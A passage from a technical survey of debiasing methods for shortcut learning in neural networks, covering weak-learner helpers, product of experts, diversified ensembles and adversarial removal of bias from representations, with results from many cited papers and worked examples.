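The helper can also be a full-size model that has barely been trained. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first checked whether large models learn shortcuts early. They added an artificial token naming a label to 30% of MNLI's hypotheses, and it matched the true label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored close to 100% on test pairs with a correct token and close to 0% on pairs with an incorrect one.

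An early checkpoint turned out to be a poor helper, though, because it was too unsure of itself. It typically gave its predicted label a probability of about 0.4, when a uniform guess over three labels gives 0.33. If the main model's examples are weighted by 1 − b(y), nearly all the weights then lie between 0.6 and 0.7, which is almost ordinary training. Utama and colleagues instead trained a copy of BERT on 2,000 random MNLI examples for three epochs, long enough to make it confident. They plugged its outputs for the remaining examples into the three losses from the previous section. HANS accuracy was about the same as with a helper built for word overlap:

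| Loss | Helper built for overlap | Helper trained on 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 |

Ordinary training scored 61.5%. Utama and colleagues also tested the confidence-regularised models on four other inference datasets. The model trained against the weak learner improved on all four, while the one trained against overlap improved on two and got worse on the other two. The weak-learner model's gains averaged only about 1.1 points, but they suggest that the method did more than reduce reliance on the one cue that HANS measures.

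The drawback of a helper with several shortcuts is that it discounts more of the training data. With the product, accuracy on MNLI fell to 80.7%, 2.2 points lower than with the overlap model. To recover some of this, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the helper's output by raising its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8 during training, and then renormalising. That brought MNLI back to 81.9% but lowered the HANS score by 1.7 points. In a test on duplicate questions, letting the power fall to 0 returned the main model to roughly its original reliance on the shortcut. Apparently, a model kept away from a shortcut early in training can still learn it at the end.

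### Training both models together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small and a large model at the same time. The loss has two terms:

loss(product of both models) + 0.2 · loss(small model alone).

Either model could learn a simple cue, but both loss terms fall when the small model learns it, and only the large model can represent the complicated patterns. The loss only weakly favors this division, so the large model may still learn some of the shortcut.

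To separate the models more cleanly, Clark and colleagues try to make the models' outputs independent given the label. At every training step, they fit a small classifier on top of each model to predict the label as well as possible from that model alone, then multiply the classifiers' predictions. Suppose a cue favours entailment by 4 to 1 and both models have learned it. Each classifier correctly gives odds of 4 to 1, so the product is 16 to 1, which is too confident and raises the loss. Training can fix this only by removing the cue from one of the two models.

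On VQA-CP, the large model scored 66.1%, compared with 57.7% after ordinary training and 37.3% without the independence step. Clark and colleagues raised the score to 68.4% by using the small model at test time to rule out answers to which it assigned almost no probability. Some of the patterns the small model learns are valid, since a question that starts with "How many" does need a number as its answer. Using a bias-only model built for the known bias gave 70.3%.

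The method gained less on HANS (from 61.0% to 64.4%) and on photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds (from 78.4% to 80.0%). On the photographs, a helper built for backgrounds reached 87.7%, while the method's independence step hurt performance slightly. Clark and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.2 using data with the same shifted distribution as the tests. They kept one value for all tasks, which limits the problem, but choosing it still required knowing what the shift looked like.

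A small helper can also come from inside the main model. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the helper from the main model's shallow representations, train both together, and report competitive results on three language tasks. This may not work in every set-up. Clark and colleagues got no improvement when they built their helper on layer 3 or 6 of BERT, and they suspect that even BERT's lower layers can represent a great deal.

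### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues also train two networks at once, but theirs can have the same architecture. What limits the helper is its loss. If p is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its generalised cross-entropy loss is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary one, −log p. For larger q, the gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q, so examples that the helper already gets right count for more. In ordinary training, an example with p = 0.1 has a gradient on the correct label's logit 9 times as large as that of an example with p = 0.9. With q = 0.7, it is only about 2 times as large. Since easy examples far outnumber hard ones in a biased dataset, the helper keeps reinforcing whatever it learned first.

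The main model minimises its ordinary loss with a weight on each example:

weight = helper's loss / (helper's loss + main model's loss).

Suppose the main model assigns the correct label a probability of 50% on every example, while the helper assigns it 95% on bias-aligned examples and 5% on bias-conflicting ones. The weights are 0.07 for aligned examples and 0.81 for conflicting ones. In a dataset with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples, the conflicting ones would get 38% of the total weight instead of 5%.

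On Colored MNIST, this recovered much of what ordinary training lost:

| Bias-aligned training images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 |

It's striking that Learning from Failure beats group DRO here, because group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group and needs a bias label for every training image. Group DRO did better on photographs of faces. With hair colour as the task and gender as the shortcut, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces was 52.5% with ordinary training, 81.2% with Learning from Failure and 83.4% with group DRO. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions in unusual places. Learning from Failure raised average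 accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%.

These methods all rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the task. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found this pattern in a medical dataset where the source of an X-ray correlated with pneumonia. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the source instead, but a network trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of using pneumonia. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) bases another method on the same assumption. A weak learner may entirely miss shortcut cues that take longer to learn.

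### What else a weak learner gets right

These methods treat any example the helper solves as one that a shortcut solves. Utama and colleagues collected data that test this assumption, although they used the data to make a different point. They trained ten helpers on different samples of MNLI and split the development examples by whether a simple overlap model got them right. The helpers were right on 79% to 85% of the examples the overlap model got right and 56% to 59% of those it got wrong. Splitting the examples with a model that reads only the hypothesis gave 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%.

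The helpers rely on both shortcuts, but they are still right on about half of the examples where one of the shortcuts fails, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of those correct answers may come from the other shortcut or from one that nobody has named. Some probably also come from a limited understanding of the sentences, and the main model's loss discounts those examples too.

The problem gets worse as the helper gets larger. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger versions of BERT. As the helper's size increased, the main model's score on the misleading half of HANS rose for a while and its MNLI score slowly fell. With a helper of 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the misleading half right, but only 3% of the half where overlap is correct and 28% of MNLI, which is less than guessing would give. The helper already classified most of the training data correctly,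 so the main model learned mostly from the remaining examples and ended up with roughly the opposite of the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues had the same problem. When they trained their small models first and froze them, as in their 2019 method, results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. Giving both models the same capacity was often worse than no debiasing. In Learning from Failure, the helper's loss keeps it from becoming too good. When Nam and colleagues trained the helper with the ordinary loss instead, it learned part of the task as well as the colour, and accuracy on Colored MNIST dropped from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training.

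A helper can also be too weak. One that Utama and colleagues trained got stuck at 33%. If such a helper spreads its probability evenly, the product equals the main model's output and the method has no effect. This failure is at least easy to notice, and Utama and colleagues recommend discarding the helper and drawing a new sample.

The helper's confidence is harder to get right. Utama and colleagues chose helpers that were right on 60% to 70% of unseen examples but gave most of their predictions more than 90% confidence. These helpers are deliberately miscalibrated, which seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues' finding that calibrating the bias-only model improves the product. Both results can hold, because a helper that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.4 may be reasonably calibrated and still be little use for identifying biased examples. The best helper would be both informative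 and calibrated. But Xiong and colleagues used hand-built bias-only models, so their results don't measure how much calibration would help a weak learner.

### Looking at more than the helper's answer

One way to avoid giving too little weight to useful examples is to compare how the two models reached their answers. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) points out that the main model may solve an example differently from the helper, in which case there is no reason to reduce the example's weight. The method computes attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, for both models and includes the similarity between the two sets of scores in the product-of-experts loss. In the banker and judge example, a main model that relied on the verb and its subject would have different scores from a helper that relied on the repeated words.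 The paper reports better results on shifted test data for inference and fact checking, with no loss on ordinary data. The method depends on accurate attributions, which is a substantial assumption.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) has a similar aim but replaces the single helper with several, all trained with generalised cross-entropy on varied data. It uses their combined output to decide on which images the main model should agree or disagree with them.

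BLIND, a method by Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, gives the helper a different job. It receives the main model's representation and predicts whether the main model will get the example right, without knowing what the task is. If that is predictable, Orgad and Belinkov argue, the main model is probably relying on something simple. The loss on an example is

−(1 − s)^γ · log p(y),

where s is the probability that the helper gave to what actually happened, success or failure. With γ = 2 and s = 0.9, the example's weight is only 0.01. This also applies to predictable mistakes, which is odd at first sight, because a bias-conflicting example is exactly where a shortcut produces a predictable mistake. Orgad and Belinkov did try discounting only the predictable successes, and it worked less well.

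BLIND was tested on social biases, where labels such as race or gender are expensive or unavailable. In a sentiment task on tweets, the test measured the gap in the share of correctly recognised examples between two dialect groups, which stood in for race. BLIND reduced this gap from 0.267 to 0.240 for BERT, while a version that used the dialect labels reduced it to 0.124. For DeBERTa, a newer language model, the gap fell from 0.270 to 0.243, but a control in which the helper learned random labels already reduced it to 0.253. When the task was to predict a person's occupation from a biography, BERT's gap between women and men didn't shrink (0.136 and 0.137), and accuracy fell by almost 4 points. Some other fairness measures improved, so BLIND has an effect, but it is clearly weaker than the version that uses labels.

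### Several predictors that have to differ

Weak-learner methods need training examples that the weak learner gets wrong, and there are none if the shortcut predicts every training label. Other methods train several predictors that all fit the training labels but disagree on other inputs, so that one of them may rely on the core feature, though someone then has to choose that predictor from the set.

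DivDis, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives one network several output heads and minimises the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data. Suppose every 0 in the training images is red and every 1 is green, while the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of colour and digit equally often. Two heads that both use colour always agree on the unlabelled images, so their predictions share 1 bit. The predictions of a colour head and a digit head share 0 bits, so the penalty favours this pair. But if 95% of the unlabelled images pair colour and digit as in training, those predictions share 0.71 bits, and the penalty pushes at least one of the two heads towards something else. DivDis uses a small number of labelled examples from the new data to choose between the heads.

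D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues (2022), trains the predictors one after another and penalises each new one for agreeing with the earlier ones on the unlabelled data. On the balanced images, colour and digit disagree only half the time, so a predictor that reverses the colour rule there would be penalised less than one that reads the digit. The digit predictor is the best choice only on a different kind of data, where colour and digit always conflict.

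*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit et al., 2023) found that this dependence matters in practice. Each method worked well near its own favourable mix of unlabelled data but could do much worse away from it, and training more predictors didn't solve the problem. This is a serious restriction, because getting the right mix requires knowing roughly what the shortcut is.

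In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) try to avoid collecting such data. They train a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step, on the biased training set. If they stop its training at the right time, it produces combinations of features that never occurred in the data, such as a familiar shape in a new colour. Stopping too early gives poor images, and stopping too late gives copies of the biased combinations. They then train 100 image classifiers to fit the real labels and to make different predictions on 3,000 generated images, using five measures of difference, one of them adapted from DivDis.

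In their training sets, every cue predicts the label perfectly. The table gives the percentage of classifiers that still relied mainly on the shortcut, with the range over the five measures:

| Dataset and shortcut | No diversity penalty | Real images with new combinations | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, colour | 100 | 84–99 | 89–96 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 100 | 62–94 | 77–98 |
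| CelebA, pale skin | 100 | 86–100 | 91–100 |

With the generated images, some classifiers moved to another cue, which none did before, but at least three quarters stayed with the shortcut in every case, so a majority vote would still follow it. The measure adapted from DivDis moved 6% of the classifiers on the shapes, 2% on UTKFace and none on CelebA. The results in the table therefore support a much weaker claim than Scimeca and colleagues' conclusion that the generated images are enough to remove the dependence on the shortcut. Average accuracy on ordinary images also dropped in most cases. A user would still have to find the few useful classifiers, and the training data would not help with that.

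Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, train a mixture of experts instead of choosing a single predictor. For each input, a router assigns weights to several small networks, and the model outputs the weighted average of their predictions. They hope the experts will come to rely on different features. If the test data may have shifted, the model replaces the average with a pessimistic rule. One such rule finds the lowest probability that any expert gives each class, then predicts the class whose lowest probability is highest.

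Suppose an expert that relies on overlap gives entailment 70%, another expert gives it 10%, and the router puts 90% of the weight on the first. The average is 64%, so the mixture predicts entailment. The pessimistic rule instead compares each label's lowest probability from any expert, which is 10% for entailment and 30% for non-entailment, so it predicts non-entailment. This needs no unlabelled data, and Honda and colleagues tune everything on ordinary data, whereas many earlier methods used shifted data for tuning even when they claimed not to know the bias. The ordinary average can still be used on data that haven't shifted. If all the experts rely on the same shortcut, however, the pessimistic rule can't correct for it.

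### A comparison from 2025

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, reran several of these methods on BERT-base and added one of their own, InterpoLL. It uses a weak learner to sort the training data into examples that the helper gets right and examples that it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on one of the former, InterpoLL mixes in the representation of a randomly chosen example of the latter with the same label:

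z = (1 − λ) · z(solved by helper) + λ · z(not solved by helper), with λ drawn between 0 and 0.5.

This dilutes the shortcut without reducing the example's weight, so the main model can still learn from easy examples.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Symmetric FEVER | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 |
| Product, known bias | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Confidence regularisation, known bias | 84.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 52.7 |
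| Product, weak learner (Sanh and colleagues) | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 53.2 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |

The weak learner does as well as a helper that knows the bias, which confirms the main finding of 2020. But it helps little outside the tests designed for these shortcuts. On GLUE-X, which tests language models on data from other sources, the weak-learner product averaged 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary training and 72.4% for InterpoLL.

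InterpoLL also seems much less sensitive to the helper's strength. Its HANS score was 75.6% with a tiny BERT as the helper and 74.8% with BERT-large. That fits the explanation for the collapse that Sanh and colleagues saw, since a strong helper does far less damage if the examples it solves keep their full weight.

Another of their experiments concerns mislabelled examples. A helper gets these wrong too, so these methods would emphasise them. With 5% of the training labels corrupted, several reweighting methods did worse on MNLI than ordinary training, while InterpoLL did much better. But ordinary training itself fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, a surprisingly large drop for so little noise, so the result needs replication.

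Korakakis and colleagues also trained larger models, up to the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a language model from 2020, but only with ordinary training and InterpoLL. After ordinary training, T5 scored 78.9% on HANS, higher than BERT-base with any of the methods in the table. InterpoLL raised T5's score to 84.5% on HANS, and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. A larger model therefore reduces the problem, but a debiasing method can still improve the results. The comparison doesn't test whether a product with a weak learner would also help at this size.

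## Adversaries that erase a bias from the representation

Adversarial removal changes the main model's representation directly, whereas a product of experts changes only what the model gains by using the shortcut. If the representation contains no information about which hospital took an X-ray, the last layer can't use the hospital to predict the disease.

### The game between encoder and adversary

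Three networks train together. An encoder f turns the input x into a representation f(x). A task classifier c predicts the label y from f(x), and an adversary a tries to predict the bias z from it. With L as the usual logarithmic loss, training looks for

min (over f and c) max (over a) of L(c(f(x)), y) − λ · L(a(f(x)), z).

The adversary raises this value by reducing its own loss. The encoder lowers it by reducing the task classifier's loss and increasing the adversary's, and λ sets the weight of the adversary's loss.

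The adversary's loss indicates how much the representation reveals about the bias. If two hospitals supply equally many images, an adversary that can only guess which one an image came from has an average loss of 1 bit per image. An adversary with an average loss of 0.3 bits has extracted 0.7 bits per image about the hospital, and a better adversary might extract more.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) trains all three networks in a single pass with a gradient reversal layer, which appeared earlier in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns as usual to reduce its loss, while the encoder learns to increase that loss.

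The original problem was to learn from labelled data from one source, such as film reviews, how to classify unlabelled data from another, such as book reviews. The adversary guesses which source an example came from. In a toy test, the labelled points formed two interlocking half-moons, and the unlabelled points formed the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees. A small network classified all the rotated points correctly when trained with the adversary, but made mistakes without it.

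### One training step

Suppose the representation of a chest X-ray consists of two numbers, the first reflecting fluid around the lungs and the second the hospital. For a sick patient from hospital A, it is (1, 1). The task classifier has weights (1, 1), so its score is 2 and it predicts disease with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The adversary has weights (0, 2), so its score is also 2 and it predicts hospital A with probability 0.88.

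For a classifier of this kind, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation is −(1 − probability of the correct answer) times the weights. The task classifier sends back −0.12 × (1, 1) = (−0.12, −0.12), and the adversary sends back −0.12 × (0, 2) = (0, −0.24). With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns the adversary's gradient into (0, 0.24), so the encoder receives the sum (−0.12, 0.12). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it adjusts the encoder's parameters to raise the first number in the representation and lower the second. In the same step, the task classifier and the adversary update their weights to reduce their own losses.

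Without the adversary, the encoder would have raised both numbers, because the hospital also predicts the right diagnosis for this patient. With λ = 0.5, the two signals on the second number would cancel, and with a smaller λ the encoder would still strengthen the shortcut.

### What the adversary predicts

In one form of the method, the adversary predicts a bias label, such as the hospital or the patient's sex. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) applies this to images with three networks. In its digit example, one network extracts features, a second uses them to predict the digit, and a third predicts the bias, which is the colour. Müller and Berens still include an adversarial classifier in their 2026 comparison on medical images.

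The other form needs no bias labels. The adversary predicts the task label from the representation of only part of the input, which in natural language inference is the hypothesis. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so a classifier that correctly predicts the label from the hypothesis alone must be exploiting a bias in the dataset.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive this second form from an unusual objective. They would like the model to predict the premise P from the hypothesis H and the label y, because cues in the hypothesis alone don't help with that. By Bayes' rule,

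log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H).

They treat the middle term as a constant, which leaves the ordinary objective minus that of a hypothesis-only classifier. A model that ignores the premise has p(y | P, H) = p(y | H), so it scores 0 however strong the cue is. If the right label has probability 0.33 given the hypothesis alone and 0.90 given both sentences, the score is log₂(0.90/0.33) ≈ 1.4 bits. The product of experts uses the same ratio of probabilities but applies it to the predictions and does not constrain the encoder.

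### Hypothesis-only adversaries

Belinkov and colleagues first tested the method on strings of letters, where the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary network learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. A weak adversary left the score unchanged, but a strong enough one raised it to 100%.

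For real sentences, Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model labels 69% of the pairs correctly and always guessing the most common label gives 34%. They then tested it on 12 other test sets. The adversary improved accuracy on nine of them, mostly by less than 2 points. The largest gain was 6.5 points, on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence. Accuracy on SNLI fell by 1.1 points on average. They chose the adversary's settings separately for each test set using that set's development data, which may account for some of the smaller gains.

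Stronger adversaries produced larger gains on some datasets. On SICK, which seems to have no hypothesis-only bias, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 36.6%, still close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

The hard subset of SNLI should have been the clearest test, because it comes from the same source as the training data but lacks the helpful cues in the hypothesis. Accuracy on it fell from 68.0% to 66.3%, and by 4.2 points with stronger settings. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain biases. The adversary may also have made the encoder lose useful information along with the cues.

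### Question-only adversaries

In visual question answering, the adversary receives only the encoded question. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) added such an adversary to the Stacked Attention Network. On the second version of the VQA-CP benchmark, the network's score rose only from 25.0% to 27.2%.

They got a larger gain from an additional term, the difference between two entropies:

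H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image).

If the question alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer and the image reduces it to 0.2 bits, the difference is 0.8 bits. The model is trained to increase this difference, so it should be unsure before it sees the image and confident afterwards. With both terms, the score reached 33.3%, and accuracy on the original split fell only from 52.4% to 52.3%. A stronger base model gained only 1.4 points from both terms.

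On the first, more biased version of VQA-CP, the two terms raised the Stacked Attention Network's accuracy from 26.9% to 43.4%. Almost all of this gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 74.2%.

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, looked more closely at the side effects. They used a question-only adversary without the entropy term and kept 10% of the training data aside, which gave them a test with the same bias as the training set. Their results on the first version of VQA-CP were:

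| Test data | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data, all questions | 65.8 | 46.9 |
| Shifted test, all questions | 37.9 | 45.7 |
| Shifted test, yes/no | 42.6 | 77.6 |
| Shifted test, numbers | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Shifted test, other answers | 42.7 | 27.0 |

The robustness gap shrank from 28 points to about 1, but the model lost 19 points on ordinary data and gained only 8 on shifted data. On questions with varied answers, it got worse even on the test the method was meant to improve. Grand and Belinkov also found that models trained with an adversary often ignored useful words in the question and based their answers on whatever stood out in the image. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported much smaller losses on ordinary data, and Grand and Belinkov could not explain the difference.

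Training was unstable too. The reversed gradients added noise, and many runs failed to converge when the adversary had a large weight. On the second version of VQA-CP, the adversary lowered the test score from 38.8% to 36.3% when it was active from the start. When Grand and Belinkov left it off for 2,000 steps and then increased its strength over the next 4,000, the score rose to 42.3%. The same schedule didn't help on the first version, perhaps because the bias there is stronger and the model learns it before the adversary becomes active. VQA-CP has no validation set, so both groups chose their settings on the test set, and their best scores are probably too optimistic.

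### An adversary at chance

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a bias is gone once an adversary does no better than guessing. They trained a recurrent network to predict a tweet's sentiment while an adversary tried to predict the race of the tweet's author. They used dialect as a proxy for race, and both groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

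At the end of training, the adversary scored 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. It scored 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on new tweets. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so the method removed only some of the information. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier scored 63.1%.

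This can happen because the encoder only has to beat the current adversary. In the X-ray example, the encoder could flip the sign of the hospital number, making hospital A −1 and hospital B +1. An adversary trained on the old signs is then always wrong. Once the adversary adapts, the encoder can flip the sign back, and over many rounds the adversary is right about half the time. A classifier trained on the frozen representation would still identify the hospital in every image. When the representation contains hundreds of numbers, the encoder can also move the information to numbers where the adversary's weights are small.

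Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once, but none of these stopped the leakage. In the sentiment task, five adversaries reduced it to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. They also made dialect an actual shortcut by correlating it with sentiment. A new classifier then recovered dialect with 73.5% accuracy after ordinary training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.8% with one adversary and 71.5% with five. Larger adversaries increased the leakage in this setup.

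The representation retained even more of the bias after training with a hypothesis-only adversary. In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the hypothesis representation. It did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. A classifier on top of a random, untrained encoder reached 63.3%, probably because the encoder's pretrained input word vectors already contained the cues.

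Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that their question-only model answered 13.9% of the training questions correctly, compared with 24.8% for the same kind of model on an ordinary encoder. But the lower figure comes from the adversary that the encoder was trained against, so a new classifier might have answered more of them correctly.

Leakage alone doesn't prove that the task classifier uses the shortcut, so Belinkov and colleagues checked how often InferSent predicted contradiction for hypotheses with giveaway words. The adversary didn't consistently reduce this tendency. It weakened the tendency by 16% for "sleeping" and 38% for "eats", but strengthened it by 8% for "driving" and 19% for "asleep".

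Another method was more successful at changing the model's behaviour. It pairs some hypotheses with random premises and reverses the gradient on those pairs. With suitable settings, the model relied much less on giveaway words, but accuracy fell sharply. The version that did best on validation data scored 78.3% on SNLI, down from 84.2%, and 55.6% on the hard subset, down from 68.0%.

### Many adversaries at once

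Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, asked whether more adversaries could remove the hypothesis-only bias. Their loss for n adversaries is

(1 − λ) · L(task) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ L(adversary i).

Each adversary starts from different random weights, so several of them can cover parts of the representation that a single one would miss. After training on SNLI, Stacey and colleagues froze the encoder, trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis representation and reported the highest accuracy among them:

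| Adversaries in training | 256 numbers in the representation | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

Adding adversaries helps most when the representation is large, but the size of the representation matters more. A single adversary removes more of the bias from a representation of 256 numbers than 20 adversaries remove from one of 2,048. Every value in the table is still above the 34% that guessing would give.

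The table covers only linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. When Stacey and colleagues used ten linear adversaries on the largest representation, a new linear classifier reached 56%, but a non-linear one reached 66%, as high as a linear classifier reaches without an adversary. Non-linear adversaries reduced the non-linear classifier's score only to 62%. Ganin and colleagues had already noted that their theoretical guarantee holds only if the adversary can represent every rule that the task classifier can. A linear adversary offers little protection if the task classifier is more powerful.

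Stacey and colleagues also tested whether removing more of the bias makes a model more robust. On the hard subset of SNLI, one adversary added 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and an ensemble of 20 added 1.6, which was. Over 13 test sets, including SNLI itself, the average gain was 1.6 points with one adversary, 2.5 with the ensemble and 1.2 with the product of experts by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

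Two sets account for most of the ensemble's lead. It gained 12.2 points on FN+ and 13.5 on SPR, where the ordinary model had scored 38% and 30%. On the other 11 sets, the average gain was 0.6 points for the ensemble and 0.5 for the product of experts. The product of experts gained much more on the hard subset (4.2 points) but lost 3.9 points on ordinary SNLI data. The ensemble gained 0.8 points on ordinary SNLI data, which is surprising because the shortcut works there and losing it should lower the score. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general effect of adversarial training, a possibility that Stacey and colleagues raise about earlier work.

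These experiments on text used recurrent encoders, so they don't establish how much a large pretrained transformer would leak.

### When the task needs the erased information

In one SNLI pair that Belinkov and colleagues quote, the premise is "A dog runs through the woods near a cottage" and the hypothesis, which contradicts it, is "The dog is sleeping on the ground". In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses that contain "sleeping" are contradictions, so a hypothesis-only adversary can use the word as a cue. To defeat this adversary completely, the encoder would have to remove the information that the dog is sleeping, and the task classifier could then no longer detect the conflict with running. This may be why Belinkov and colleagues found that almost all of the bias remained while accuracy on SNLI fell by less than a point. A product of experts lets the encoder keep the word.

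The same problem would arise with word overlap. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor" but not "The dentist saw the actor". Suppose an adversary were trained to predict from the representation of both sentences whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. An encoder that hid this would also have to hide that the premise doesn't mention a dentist, which is why the second hypothesis doesn't follow.

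Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they made their adversary too strong. The question encoding lost even the question's type, so the model no longer learned that "What color" questions need a colour as the answer. The entropy term made the method less sensitive to the adversary's strength, but very large weights on that term also lowered the score.

A label such as the hospital is a better target for the adversary, because the signs of disease in an X-ray don't depend on which hospital took it. But if hospital and disease are strongly correlated in the training data, an encoder can't remove all information about the hospital without also losing information about the disease.

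## Adversarial and virtual adversarial perturbation

The adversaries in the previous section are classifiers trained to detect a bias in the representation, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make them fail. "Adversarial training" also refers to a method that finds a small change to the input that raises the model's loss, then trains the model to resist that change. Du and colleagues list both methods under the same name because both set a minimisation against a maximisation. Perturbing the input requires no description of the bias, since the user only chooses how much the input may change.

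*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) presents results suggesting that adversarial training often makes models rely more on shortcuts. According to the paper, the prevailing argument had been that tiny perturbations fool models because the models rely on spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate. If that were generally true, a model that resists the attacker would have to give up its shortcuts.

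### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the model, δ is the perturbation and ε is the radius within which the adversary may move the input. What the radius allows depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each number in the input separately. The ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of all the changes, so under these two norms the adversary has one budget for the whole input.

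For a neural network, the inner maximum has no simple formula, so the training program approximates it by gradient ascent. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that raises the loss, and pulls the result back if it has left the allowed region. Suppose the gradient for an input of two numbers is (0.3, −0.4) and ε is 0.1. One full step gives a perturbation of (0.06, −0.08) under ℓ2 and (0.1, −0.1) under ℓ∞. More steps usually find a perturbation that raises the loss further, but each one requires another forward and backward pass.

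The objective assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the radius. Nothing in it distinguishes a core feature from a shortcut.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replace the correct label with the model's own current prediction. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises the largest change in that prediction within the radius:

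penalty(x) = max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c)/q(c) ).

The divergence is 0 if the prediction doesn't change. If it changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.33 bits. The full objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus α times the average penalty over all examples, labelled or not.

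VAT needs no label for the penalty because both distributions come from the model. The model's prediction on the original input serves as a "virtual" label. Training holds this label fixed and moves the prediction on the perturbed input towards it. VAT therefore penalises changes in a prediction rather than errors. A model that relies on word overlap may wrongly give "The lawyer visited the doctors" a 95% chance of following from "The doctors visited the lawyer", but it incurs almost no penalty if that probability barely changes under perturbation.

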